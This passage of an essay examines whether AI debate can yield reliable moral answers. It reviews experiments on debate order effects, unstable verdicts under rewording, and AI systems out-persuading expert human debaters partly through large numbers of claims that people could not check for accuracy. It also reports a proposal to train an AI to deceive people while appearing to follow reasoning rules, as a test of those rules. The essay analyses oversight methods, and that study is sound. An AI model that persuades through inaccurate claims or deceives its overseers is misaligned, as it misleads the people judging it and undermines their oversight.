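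Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge tested the critic's objections instead of just noting them. Further replies between the models had no measurable effect, so a single critique provided nearly all the benefit. Five sets of models are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge, but their explanation fits the older results. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises experiments from 2023 and 2024 in which judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. The gains were clearest when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see.

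Each condition is hard to meet in ethics. In the debate about the dentist and the charity, nobody can show that Bob is better than Carla at recognising where a duty ends, and Carla can't test his claim about fair shares the way she could test a program by running it.

### A thousand quarrels from Reddit

Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, had AI models debate moral questions that have no agreed answer. They took the questions from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel they have had and strangers decide who was at fault. From 3,272 posts written in early 2025, the researchers chose the 1,000 on which commenters disagreed most. The models could give one of five verdicts: the narrator was at fault, the other party was, everyone was, no one was, or more information was needed.

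The main debaters were GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. These debates had no judge. Two or three models gave verdicts with explanations until they all agreed or had completed four rounds. Their instructions were to make the correct verdict their first priority and not to change their answer just to reach agreement.

In the parallel format, two models answered at the same time, then read each other's answers before the next round. Claude and GPT gave the same verdict in the first round on 66.1% of the dilemmas, and the other two pairs did so on about half. Most of the debates that began in disagreement ended in agreement by the fourth round. The last column of the table comes from a separate run in which the models were told to prioritize convincing their opponent.

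| Pair | How often each model changed its verdict | No agreement after four rounds | No agreement when told to convince |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT | Claude 28.2%, GPT 3.1% | 9.4% | 18.4% |
| Claude and Gemini | Claude 34.1%, Gemini 33.3% | 11.5% | 15.4% |
| GPT and Gemini | GPT 0.6%, Gemini 41.2% | 17.4% | 23.9% |

GPT-4.1 rarely changed its verdicts. It initially disagreed with Gemini on 464 dilemmas and changed its verdict on six of them, while Gemini changed its verdict on 412. GPT was also by far the most lenient of the three models, finding the narrator not at fault in about 80% of its opening verdicts, compared with a little over half for the others. On their own, these debates would suggest that GPT had the better arguments, or at least the firmest opinions.

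The sequential format, in which one model read the other's verdict before giving its own, rules out the second explanation. When Claude went first, nearly 90% of its debates with GPT ended in the first round, because GPT agreed with Claude's verdict. When GPT went first, only about 40% did. So GPT kept to a verdict it had already given, but usually adopted Claude's if it hadn't yet given one.

Sachdeva and van Nuenen measured both tendencies with a statistical model that allows for each AI model's usual preferences and for differences between the dilemmas. GPT's odds of giving a verdict were 8.3 times as high if it had given that verdict in the previous round, and 9.2 times as high if it had seen another model give it earlier in the same round. For example, seeing a verdict just beforehand would raise GPT's chance of choosing it from 40% to 86%. The corresponding figures were 2.8 and 5.2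 for Gemini, and 4.4 and 1.03 for Claude, so seeing another model's verdict first made practically no difference to Claude's choice.

The order in which the models spoke could also determine who got the blame. In sequential debates among all three models, nearly every dilemma ended in agreement. When GPT went first and Claude last, in more than 70% of cases the agreed verdict was that the narrator was not at fault, but this effect disappeared when Claude went second.

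The format affected verdicts even before the models had exchanged any arguments. When Gemini judged the dilemmas alone, it found the narrator not at fault about 27% of the time, and three separate runs gave almost the same figure. In the first round of parallel debates, before it had seen its opponent's response, the figure was about 51%. The debate instructions alone were apparently enough to change its verdicts. GPT's and Claude's verdicts changed much less.

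Sachdeva and van Nuenen also looked at the values in the models' explanations, using another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to label each explanation with up to five values from a list of 48. GPT's explanations drew more often on personal autonomy and honest communication, while Claude's and Gemini's put more weight on empathy and on talking things through. Two models typically shared about three of their five values when they agreed on a verdict, and about two when they disagreed. The overlap grew by 30–60% in debates that moved from disagreement to agreement, and by at most 17% in debates that never reached agreement.

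This seems to support the starting-points explanation of philosophers' disagreement, since models that weighed different values gave different verdicts. But it isn't clear whether the values led to the verdicts or the other way round. A model that has just adopted its opponent's verdict has to give reasons for it, and the easiest ones to give are the ones its opponent just used. The labels are also rather subjective. When a person labelled 100 of the explanations, the overlap between their labels and the AI labels was about the same as the overlap between two models that agree with each other.

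The experiment shows that agreement between models can depend on which one speaks first, which is a reason not to treat agreement as a sign that they have found the right answer. It doesn't show whether debate improves moral verdicts, because it had no standard for which verdicts were correct. Without one, there is no way to tell whether a model that changed its mind was persuaded by a good argument or gave up a good answer.

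The quarrels are also unlike the central disputes of ethics. Many of them depend on what somebody intended or what the narrator left out, and two people who agree about every moral principle could still disagree about those. Judging who was rude at a wedding, for example, doesn't require choosing between consequentialism and deontology. The three models are now well out of date and, unlike newer ones, didn't reason at length before answering. Sachdeva and van Nuenen also ran each experiment only once. The totals are probably still reliable, but some individual quarrels might well end differently in a second run.

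### Debating against one's own view

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* describes an experiment closer to AI debate, in which debaters competed to win before a judge. The researchers began with 300 questions. Most were moral choices, such as whether to break a promise to obey the law, and 50 were contentious matters of opinion, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity.

The researchers asked each of four models every question five times and treated the model's most common answer as its belief. They then reworded the questions and dropped any for which a model's answer changed, which left 145. "Belief" here means only that a model gives the same answer consistently, and the researchers call the method relatively weak.

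Before some of the debates, a model could choose which side to defend. The researchers gave it a description of a judge whose outlook conflicted with its own belief. For example, a model that put duty above retribution might get a description of a vindictive judge who approved of vigilantes. The models often switched to the side the judge seemed likely to favour, but they seldom switched when they received no description of the judge.

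If debaters learn what their judges think about animals or abortion, their opening answers may repeat the judges' existing opinions rather than give what the judges would think after long reflection, which is a problem for a moral oracle.

A weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged the debates and was instructed to be objective. All four debaters won more often when they defended the side they believed. The researchers take this as support for the 2018 claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. The result is the most direct evidence on that claim for questions without known answers. It would be good news if it held up, because debaters would then have an advantage when arguing for what they believe, even on moral questions.

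However, a simpler explanation is that the judge shared the debaters' beliefs. The debaters had many beliefs in common, such as consistently putting obeying the law ahead of keeping a promise. The judge is also a language model, so it probably leans the same way. A debater defending its own belief would then usually be defending the judge's belief too, and would win more often even if honesty gave it no advantage. The researchers measured the debaters' beliefs but not the judge's, so they can't separate these explanations. Debates between two models with opposite beliefs, before a judge known to have no opinion, would be a better test.

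The results on argument quality seem to favour the simpler explanation. The researchers had another model, GPT-5-chat, compare arguments that the same debater had made for each side of a question. GPT-5-chat tended to prefer the argument against the debater's belief, and found it clearer and more relevant. So the arguments that won debates tended to look worse in isolation. The researchers suggest that defending a position one doesn't hold takes more effort and leads to more elaborate arguments, as lying does in people. Perhaps unpopular conclusions also need better arguments than popular ones, and lose debates even when they have them.

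Persuasive skill also made a difference. OpenAI's o3 won more than 70% of debates where both models argued each side of every question, so its success can't have come from getting the easier side. AI debate normally uses two copies of one model, which should cancel out such differences in skill but not the advantage of speaking last. In sequential debates, the judge favoured the second speaker in nearly every pairing of models.

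The experiment also came close to testing whether the judge's verdicts were stable, because the judge heard different models debate each question many times. When the debaters spoke simultaneously, the judge gave 24 verdicts per question, and on average 84.5% of them favoured the same side. If the judge had chosen at random, the more common side would still have received about 58% of the verdicts, so the judge was much more consistent than chance.

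The researchers think it more likely that the judge's prior beliefs substantially influenced its steady verdicts than that one side had the better case. They had also dropped every question on which a debater wavered, so the remaining questions were probably easier than most for language models to agree about. The judge was always the same model, so the experiment couldn't show whether a person, or a model with a different outlook, would have reached the same verdicts.

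### The same story told differently

A verdict that stays the same when the debaters change may still depend on the question's wording. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, tested this without debates, using 2,939 dilemmas from the same Reddit forum. They had a model rewrite each dilemma in eleven ways meant to leave the underlying conflict unchanged. Two people checked 100 of the rewrites and judged that all of them kept the conflict the same. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B then gave their verdicts.

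Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also varied how they asked for the verdict on a sample of the dilemmas. The first row of the table shows how often a model's verdicts differed across three runs with nothing changed.

| What changed | Share of verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.3% |
| A trivial detail | 7.5% |
| A remark that might win or lose sympathy | 10.8% |
| The point of view of the story | 24.3% |
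| The model had to explain before giving its verdict | 22.8% |
| The instructions moved to the system prompt, which is separate from the user's message | 22.5% |
| No request for a verdict, only the story | 55.0% |

Mentioning the weather or leaving out a sentence changed the verdicts no more than asking again did. Retelling the story in the third person, or without the forum's usual phrases, changed about a quarter of the verdicts. Of the changes caused by rewriting, 58% moved the narrator from guilty to innocent or the other way round.

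In one dilemma, a man tried to talk his girlfriend out of drinking Earl Grey tea because caffeine made her anxious, and she felt judged. Three of the four models gave the verdict that no one was at fault. The researchers then replaced his closing question about whether he had been wrong with "I don't think I did anything wrong here." Three models now gave the verdict that he was at fault. He had treated his girlfriend the same way in both versions, though a person might also think slightly less of him after reading the new ending.

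Some changes to a story could reasonably affect the verdict. Telling it in the third person may make the narrator's motives less vivid, and motives are morally relevant, as van Nuenen and Sachdeva concede. The 55% figure is also somewhat uncertain. When the models received only the story, they often gave advice without blaming anyone, and another model had to sort their replies into the five verdicts. Two people who checked a sample of those replies agreed with each other on the exact verdict only 66% of the time.

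That caution doesn't apply to changing where the instructions appear or whether the explanation comes before the verdict, because neither change adds anything to the story. Each change altered more than a fifth of the verdicts. Philosophers also change their answers when cases are reordered or reworded. But a philosopher's answer influences at most a few readers, whereas if developers used a model as the judge in debate training, the effects of its prompt would carry into every answer the trained system gave.

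The unstable verdicts were mostly on close cases. Rewriting the story changed a model's verdict 8.9% of the time when it had originally blamed only the other party, and 50.6% of the time when it had originally blamed everyone. This is a problem for a moral oracle, because people would mainly consult one about questions where both sides have a point.

Four models that reason at length before answering still changed 19.4% of their verdicts across the different versions and formats. Where researchers could read the reasoning, it often included a check on the model's first conclusion. When a model made such a check in all three formats of a dilemma, its verdicts agreed across the formats only 37.9% of the time, compared with 76.2% when it did so in none of them. The checking probably didn't cause the instability, since difficult dilemmas would lead to both.

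Since these models judged alone, the results don't show how easily a debate's verdict would change. Debate might make verdicts steadier, because an opponent can retell the story from the other side and the judge sees both versions. It might also make them less steady, because the judge has two more sets of words to react to. Researchers could test this by rewording the questions in an experiment like the one with 145 subjective questions and counting how many verdicts changed.

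### More persuasive than a world champion

Human judges wouldn't share all of these weaknesses, but they would face very persuasive debaters. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three of its four studies, people rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100 before and after talking with a persuader for about 15 minutes.

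The human persuaders included 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had weeks of notice, spent about eight hours on paid research, and could win prizes of up to £1,000. They moved people 8.3 points more than a conversation about a neutral topic did. The AI systems moved people 4.6 points more than the debaters did. After 43 of the debaters had practised against the AI and seen what it would have said in their place, they still moved people about four points less than the AI did.

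The fourth study measured how much of a £1 bonus people chose to give to Save the Children after a conversation with an AI system or with a professional fundraiser whose firm had worked for the charity. The AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the fundraisers by about 7 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it provided. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The restriction also cut the AI's factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the 13 groups of persuaders in the first two studies, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were.

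The number of *accurate* claims was a worse predictor, at 75%. People also seemed largely unable to tell when a persuader was getting things wrong. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that it had lied or made things up. These are correlations, so they don't prove that false claims persuade as well as true ones, but they give no sign that the truth had much of an advantage.

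Being persuaded by a very good persuader is poor evidence that the persuader is right. Among people who initially opposed the assigned position, 48% of those who talked with an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% of those who talked with a human. If the AI could win over 48% of opponents whether its position was right or wrong, its success should not change the odds that the position is right. Successful persuasion, like a philosopher's endorsement of an argument, is evidence only if it is more likely for true conclusions than for false ones.

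AI debate is supposed to create such a difference by adding an opponent. The people in these conversations heard only one side, so the results don't show that debate fails. An equally skilled opponent could have pointed out the inaccurate claims, and limiting the length of each turn would remove much of the advantage of saying more. But an opponent who has to answer 37 claims may run out of turns before reaching the false ones. Presentation can also sway judges who hear both sides. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about detective puzzles. They found that changing how one side presented its case moved verdicts towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points, whether or not it was accusing the real culprit.

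Those puzzles had known solutions, so the researchers could tell when a debater's presentation had misled a judge. But if an eloquent debater persuades a judge that fair shares matter less than he had thought, he has no established answer to check whether he learned something or was only swayed by the eloquence.

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months after the policy conversations. Among the 2,782 who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable. People may have forgotten good arguments, so the decline doesn't show that they were wrong to change their minds. But if debate is meant to find the answer people would give after long reflection, a verdict recorded a few minutes after the last argument may be a poor guide to that answer. Experimenters might partly test such verdicts by asking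 the judges of moral debates the same question again some months later.

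## What does the record predict for more capable AI debaters?

Most of the models in those experiments are already out of date, and their successors will be better at finding arguments and objections. Whether that makes AI debate a better source of moral answers depends on why philosophers disagree.

### What to expect if each explanation is right

The table shows what each of the four explanations predicts will happen as debaters become more capable. Experimenters could measure everything in it without knowing the right answer to any moral question.

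| Explanation | Agreement between independently trained models | Dependence on starting points | Verdict stability as rounds are added | Dependence on the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited debaters | Rises with ability, even on questions of theory | Shrinks, as models that began with different views come to share one | Rises, once debaters can find the decisive arguments | Shrinks, among judges who can follow the debate |
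| Starting points | Rises only if training gives the models similar starting points | Persists and becomes easier to see | Rises before any one judge, once the debate reaches an end claim | Persists and comes down to a few end claims |
| No single answer | Only shared training brings the models together | Persists, unless the models agree that there is no answer | May not rise, though able debaters might win more often by arguing that there is no answer | Persists, unless judges accept that there is no answer |
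| Institutional | High as soon as the rewards change, then rises little with ability | Small from the beginning | High from the beginning | Small from the beginning |

The institutional explanation differs from the others because AI debaters have no careers. If professional incentives kept philosophers from agreeing, even mediocre AI debaters should agree more than philosophers do. Developers could test this by training two sets of equally capable models, rewarding one for original objections and the other for answers that survive criticism, and then comparing how often the models in each set agree.

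Some observations would fit every explanation in the table. Commercial models may agree because their developers trained them on much of the same text, and a single judge may give stable verdicts because it resists counterarguments. Better debaters should also catch more factual errors whichever explanation is right.

To separate the limited-debaters explanation from the starting-points explanation, experimenters would need models and judges that start with very different moral views. A developer could train one family of models mostly on writers who put everyone's wellbeing first, and another mostly on writers who put duties to family and community first. The two families would debate before judges from both camps, and the experiment would be repeated with each new generation of models. The gap between the families should narrow if philosophers disagree only because they are limited debaters,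 but remain if they disagree because they argue from different starting points. In the second case, the debates should also keep ending at the same few end claims.

Suppose that agreement between two such families has a probability of 0.6 on the limited-debaters explanation and 0.1 on the starting-points explanation. Observing it would multiply the odds in favour of limited debaters by six. Agreement among ordinary commercial models might have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, in which case it would multiply the odds by only about 1.1. (All four figures are invented.)

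A failure to agree would be harder to interpret, because supporters of the limited-debaters explanation could always reply that the debaters weren't capable enough. To make their view testable, they would have to say in advance how capable debaters need to be. The starting-points and no-single-answer explanations are also hard to tell apart, because a question with no answer looks much like one whose answer can't be reached by argument.

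Existing studies mostly measure the kind of agreement that is consistent with every row of the table. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, leading models from three developers gave the same judgment on short moral cases 91.2% of the time on average, compared with 88.1% for the human annotators. Size had mixed effects. The larger of two Gemma models matched the annotators' majority judgment more often than the smaller one (85.9% against 78.5%), but in another family the larger model did no better.

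Researchers also disagree about whether larger models come closer to human opinion. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that they do, using an experiment that collected 40 million human decisions about what driverless cars should do in unavoidable accidents. But *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* reports that as developers' models became more capable, most moved further from the average American's ratings of how wrong various acts are. Models from the same developer also tended to resemble one another.

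Both results may be right, since they concern different judgments. The clustering by developer fits the starting-points explanation, but the study covers only 116 short scenarios and can't show what caused the clustering. Some models may not have firm starting points. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) tested whether models reason consistently across ethical schools of thought and found contradiction rates from near zero to 78%.

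### Is philosophy an ordinary science?

Timothy Williamson, a former professor of logic at Oxford, thinks philosophy is a science, though like mathematics it isn't a natural science. In his view, it differs from other sciences no more than they differ from each other, and it advances through small contributions from thousands of researchers.

*Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct*, a post from April 2026, applies Williamson's view of philosophy to AI. If AI systems can use the methods of the natural and formal sciences, they should also be able to do philosophy, because the methods largely overlap. If philosophical progress is incremental, many copies of a model could work on small problems at the same time. We might then expect debaters that are good at science to start agreeing about ethics too.

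The post nevertheless concludes, without much confidence, that Wei Dai is more likely to be right than Williamson. In a 2023 comment quoted in the post, Dai observed that people understand how science works much better than how philosophy works. He added that the methods people use in the two don't look very similar, so it would be suspicious if the same AI techniques happened to suit both.

Dai sharpens the challenge in a reply to the post. Science has a formal model in Solomonoff induction, an idealised rule for making predictions that favours simpler hypotheses, and mathematics has logic and set theory. Dai argues that these models are far from perfect but that philosophy has nothing close to them, and asks why people understand philosophy so much less well if it is just another science.

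Philosophy may be held back by a lack of experiments rather than the lack of a formal model. Newton and Darwin worked long before Ray Solomonoff published his formal theory of induction in the 1960s, and most scientists have managed without it because experiments exposed their mistakes. Moral philosophers mostly have no such check, so Dai could be right about AI for this simpler reason.

Dai had given something close to that reason in *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* (2024). Image generators at the time produced beautiful landscapes but often drew hands with four or six fingers. Dai did not think this would last, because anyone can recognise a bad hand and developers can always photograph more good ones. Generators did get much better at hands, as Dai later noted. Dai saw philosophy as a harder problem, because developers can't easily produce more good philosophy or tell how well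 a model is doing at it.

One commenter asked why models wouldn't learn philosophical skill from the existing literature and from human feedback, including debate. They may well learn to write what philosophers admire. But admired philosophers disagree with one another, so this wouldn't necessarily bring the models closer to agreement.

### More capable, but no closer to agreement

Matthew Adelstein is more hopeful than Dai. In a guest essay on AI and philosophy, which Forethought published in July 2026 under his pen name, Bentham's Bulldog, he gives odds of about 60% that people could in principle build AI systems that find the right answers to important moral questions, but he doesn't say when. He argues that progress could be quick because philosophy doesn't need laboratories, and that a world with superintelligent AI would have a vast supply of intellectual labour for devising better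 methods. Natural selection shaped people to reproduce rather than to philosophise, yet they ended up knowing some philosophical truths. Developers can aim for philosophical ability directly, so Adelstein thinks they should be able to produce more of it.

The argument from evolution depends on people really knowing truths they can't verify, and some of Adelstein's examples are doubtful. He says people know that stars still exist after they recede beyond the visible universe. A reader of the Forethought essay replied that people believe this because well-tested physics implies it, not because somebody worked it out by thought alone. Adelstein also claims to know the answer to Sleeping Beauty, a puzzle in which someone is woken once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, with her memory erased in between, and the question is how confident she should be on waking that it landed heads.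 Philosophers who give the other answer presumably think they know it too.

Adelstein expects that ordinary progress will leave AI models as far from converging on ethics as philosophers are. He imagines a "GPT10" and a "Claude 8" that argue better than any human philosopher and make sensible, careful decisions. He thinks having such models would be a large improvement on leaving everything to people, but he still expects them to disagree.

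He also worries, in line with the starting-points explanation, that reasoning might only make a system's beliefs consistent, so that a system with the wrong starting points would remain in error. His 60% therefore depends on two other possibilities. Superintelligence might bring philosophical insight with it, though he finds it plausible that it would not. People might also find special methods for training AI philosophers.

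In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (January 2026), Carlsmith raises a different doubt, that there may be no single correct way to extend familiar concepts to unfamiliar cases. Much of philosophy consists of doing this. For example, people with settled views about cruelty may still have to work out whether medical experiments on pigs are acceptable. They may care a lot that AI systems extend their values as they themselves would on reflection, even if other ways are no less correct. If so, teaching an AI system to do ethics may be more like bringing it up in a culture than teaching it mathematics.

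Carlsmith leaves open whether ethics has objective answers. If it doesn't, two equally capable models that were trained differently could both reflect without making a mistake and still disagree. He says the same might be true of people, in which case someone would have to decide whose way of reflecting the models should learn.

Adelstein answers that if moral truth depends on what people would value under ideal conditions, AI systems should find it more easily, because one can verify what people would value. But nobody can put a person through a thousand years of reflection to check what they would value.

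Carlsmith's own example of manipulation shows another difficulty. An AI system might be able to predict that a person would call some way of influencing people acceptable if the case were explained one way, and manipulative if it were explained another. Asking the person can't settle the matter, since the system has to choose an explanation first. AI debate offers some protection, because an opponent can give the other explanation. But if the verdict then depends on who speaks last, the debate hasn't made it clearer what the person would think on reflection.

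Carlsmith expects sufficiently advanced AI systems to be capable of reflecting as humans would, and worries more about whether they will. Debate training doesn't obviously make this more likely. A debater gains from knowing what will sway a judge today, which may be quite different from what the judge would conclude after years of thought.

### What capability has done for mathematics

In mathematics, AI systems have improved greatly where people or computers can check the answers. When Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems, in November 2024, the leading models solved fewer than 2% of them. By July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reached gold-medal scores on International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Some systems, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, write their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.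 In a reply to Kaufman's philosophy-blog post *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers*, A. B. Jimenez-Cordero mentions a "recent deluge of AI-proved mathematical results" and suggests that AI systems produced these results largely by trying one standard technique after another until something worked.

This is good evidence that AI debaters will find long, checkable arguments that people have missed. It is much weaker evidence that they will agree about ethics. Someone could write a Lean proof that the well-paid dentist must keep giving to charity, but only by assuming something like Singer's premise as an axiom.

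Some questions that now have scientific answers began as philosophy. Kaufman argues that after millennia of credible disagreement, philosophers will clearly never agree on a "pile of truths". One reader replied that philosophers once disputed whether matter consists of atoms, and that such questions stopped being considered philosophy as people made progress on them.

More capable AI could speed up this process for the factual parts of moral questions, such as whether fish feel pain, but it is hard to see what scientists could measure to settle how much that pain matters.

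### Letting each generation grade the next

Adelstein describes a plan for training AI philosophers, which he calls an escalating ladder. Human philosophers would grade models on how well they reason, and developers would use the grades to improve the models. Once the models were somewhat better than the philosophers, the models would grade the next generation, and so on. Graders would try to assess skill rather than whether they agreed with a conclusion, unless the conclusion was so wrong that the reasoning must have failed somewhere.

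The plan requires graders to recognise philosophy that is better than their own. Adelstein finds this plausible, since many people who couldn't match Parfit can tell that he was doing very good philosophy. A reader of Adelstein's essay wasn't convinced that recognising good philosophy is easier than producing it. Even if it is, people can recognise Parfit's skill without knowing whether he was right, and many philosophers who admire him reject his conclusions. The plan could therefore produce better and better Kantians alongside better and better utilitarians. Adelstein concedes that the ideal Kantian might be no worse a philosopher than the ideal utilitarian, though he thinks enough skill would probably reveal which moral theories are true.

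Errors could also build up over generations. Suppose each generation preserves 95% of what the previous graders valued and replaces the rest with quirks of its own. After ten generations, about 60% of the original standard would be left. We can't assume the quirks would cancel out, because Goel and colleagues found that AI judges favour models whose mistakes resemble their own. The first step isn't very reliable either, since even specialists in ethics change their verdicts when the order of the cases changes.

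As a safeguard, Adelstein proposes running the process with several different models and trusting the answers on which they converge. Convergence wouldn't mean much unless each series of models started from very different moral views. Kantian philosophers could grade the first models in one series and utilitarians the first models in another, with no contact between the two series afterwards. If the tenth generations agreed with each other, that would be strong evidence against the starting-points explanation. If each series instead ended with the theory its first graders held, the graders were probably rewarding agreement with their own views.

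Researchers could also try the plan in mathematics first. Graders, and the models that succeeded them, would assess proofs only by reading them, without a formal proof checker. After several generations of models, the researchers would run the checker on the proofs. If many highly graded proofs turned out to be wrong, there would be little reason to trust the same process in ethics.

### Choosing rules by their success elsewhere

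Carl Shulman, who studies the effects of advanced AI, proposed another approach in an interview with 80,000 Hours. Researchers would write down rules of good reasoning and train models to follow them. One rule might be to consider how a dispute would look if the political sides were reversed. The researchers would then measure which rules lead to the most accurate answers on questions with knowable answers, and apply those rules to harder topics, including philosophy, without asking anyone to grade the philosophy.

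Shulman's evidence that rules can make a large difference comes from science. He says that perhaps only about half of the studies in prestigious journals replicate. Some journals now accept studies for publication before anyone knows the results, which removes the temptation for researchers to adjust the analysis until they find something interesting. Shulman says those studies replicate about as well as they should.

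He adds that the rules should be few and simple, so that nobody can hide the desired answers in them. He also says researchers should train an AI system to deceive people while appearing to follow the rules, then improve the rules until deception fails and honesty still succeeds.

Adelstein calls this "the Carl plan" and considers it arguably the most promising. In his version, several superintelligent systems would differ in how much they relied on intuitions and in whether they put intuitions about particular cases ahead of intuitions about principles. People would find out which system did best in fields such as mathematics and forecasting, then trust its answers to moral questions.

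The main objection, which Adelstein acknowledges, is that success on checkable questions may not carry over to moral ones. Tests can only separate rules that lead to different answers on the test questions. Suppose there are 64 candidate sets of rules, one for each combination of six two-way choices. Four of the choices affect answers in physics and forecasting, and testing identifies the best option for each. The other two, such as whether to give up a moral principle or a judgment about a case when they conflict, affect only moral answers. Four sets of rules would then tie for best, and they could lead to opposite answers on whether to push the man off the footbridge.

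Anna and Ben disagree in this way, and either of them could be an excellent physicist. Shulman's preference for simple rules might settle their disagreement, but philosophers also dispute whether a simpler moral theory is more likely to be true.

The reader who raised this objection with Adelstein suggested adjusting for the differences between fields, partly by asking whether the rules seem plausible in their own right. Adelstein replied that he would add a test on philosophical questions whose answers people are already confident about. The reader pointed out that this leaves open how to decide which answers count as right. Kantians and utilitarians are confident of different answers, so the result would depend on who wrote the test.

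Shulman wants to test whether the rules will carry over by trying them on very hard questions with known answers. One such test is whether a system that knew only what people knew in 1900 could have foreseen quantum mechanics. But he notes that history provides few independent tests. A model that has learned about quantum mechanics, for example, has already had a hint about nuclear weapons.

A moral version of his test would be to select rules for their success in science, give them to a model trained only on texts from before 1700, and ask it whether slavery is permissible. If the model condemned slavery when most of its sources did not, that would be impressive evidence that the rules carry over to at least one moral question. But there may not be enough text from before 1700 to train a capable model, and passing the test would not show that the rules can be trusted on questions people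 still dispute.

### Debate without a verdict

AI debate could still help people with moral questions it can't settle, for instance by exposing factual errors. Shulman mentions the old argument that letting women into a profession would be bad because women don't want to enter it. But nobody would need to keep women out of a profession they didn't want to enter. He thinks people who opposed women's rights invariably relied on false factual claims as well. A debater with time to check these claims could have challenged every one, and people with quite different values could have understood the objections.

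Debaters can also show judges where the judges' own beliefs conflict. As Anna and Ben found, people who see such a conflict learn that they have to give up one of the beliefs, but not which one.

In the same reply to Kaufman, Jimenez-Cordero argues that even if philosophers never agree on truths, they accumulate results, such as which objections each theory faces. Finding these mostly means trying many combinations of claims and objections, so he expects AI to become extremely good at it. For Singer's argument, AI would produce a list of the premises a person could deny and what each denial would commit them to.

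Debate could identify which of those premises divides people. Developers could put the debate about the dentist before twenty judges with different moral outlooks. The developers might then report that all twenty accepted the charity's figures, that nineteen thought distance made no difference, and that the judges split twelve to eight on whether people must make up for others who could help and don't. The dentist would learn much more from this than from a verdict by Carla or David alone. A developer would also learn that the answer depends on a disagreement about values, which is when Irving and Askell would have an AI system fall back on inaction or further human deliberation.

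Under the ordinary rules, a debater who is winning has no reason to reveal that the verdict depends on who is judging. A debater who is losing on the facts has an incentive to blame a difference in values instead. Developers could address both problems by rewarding debaters for predicting where the judges will split, and by counting a split as moral only if it remains after judges on both sides have accepted the same facts.
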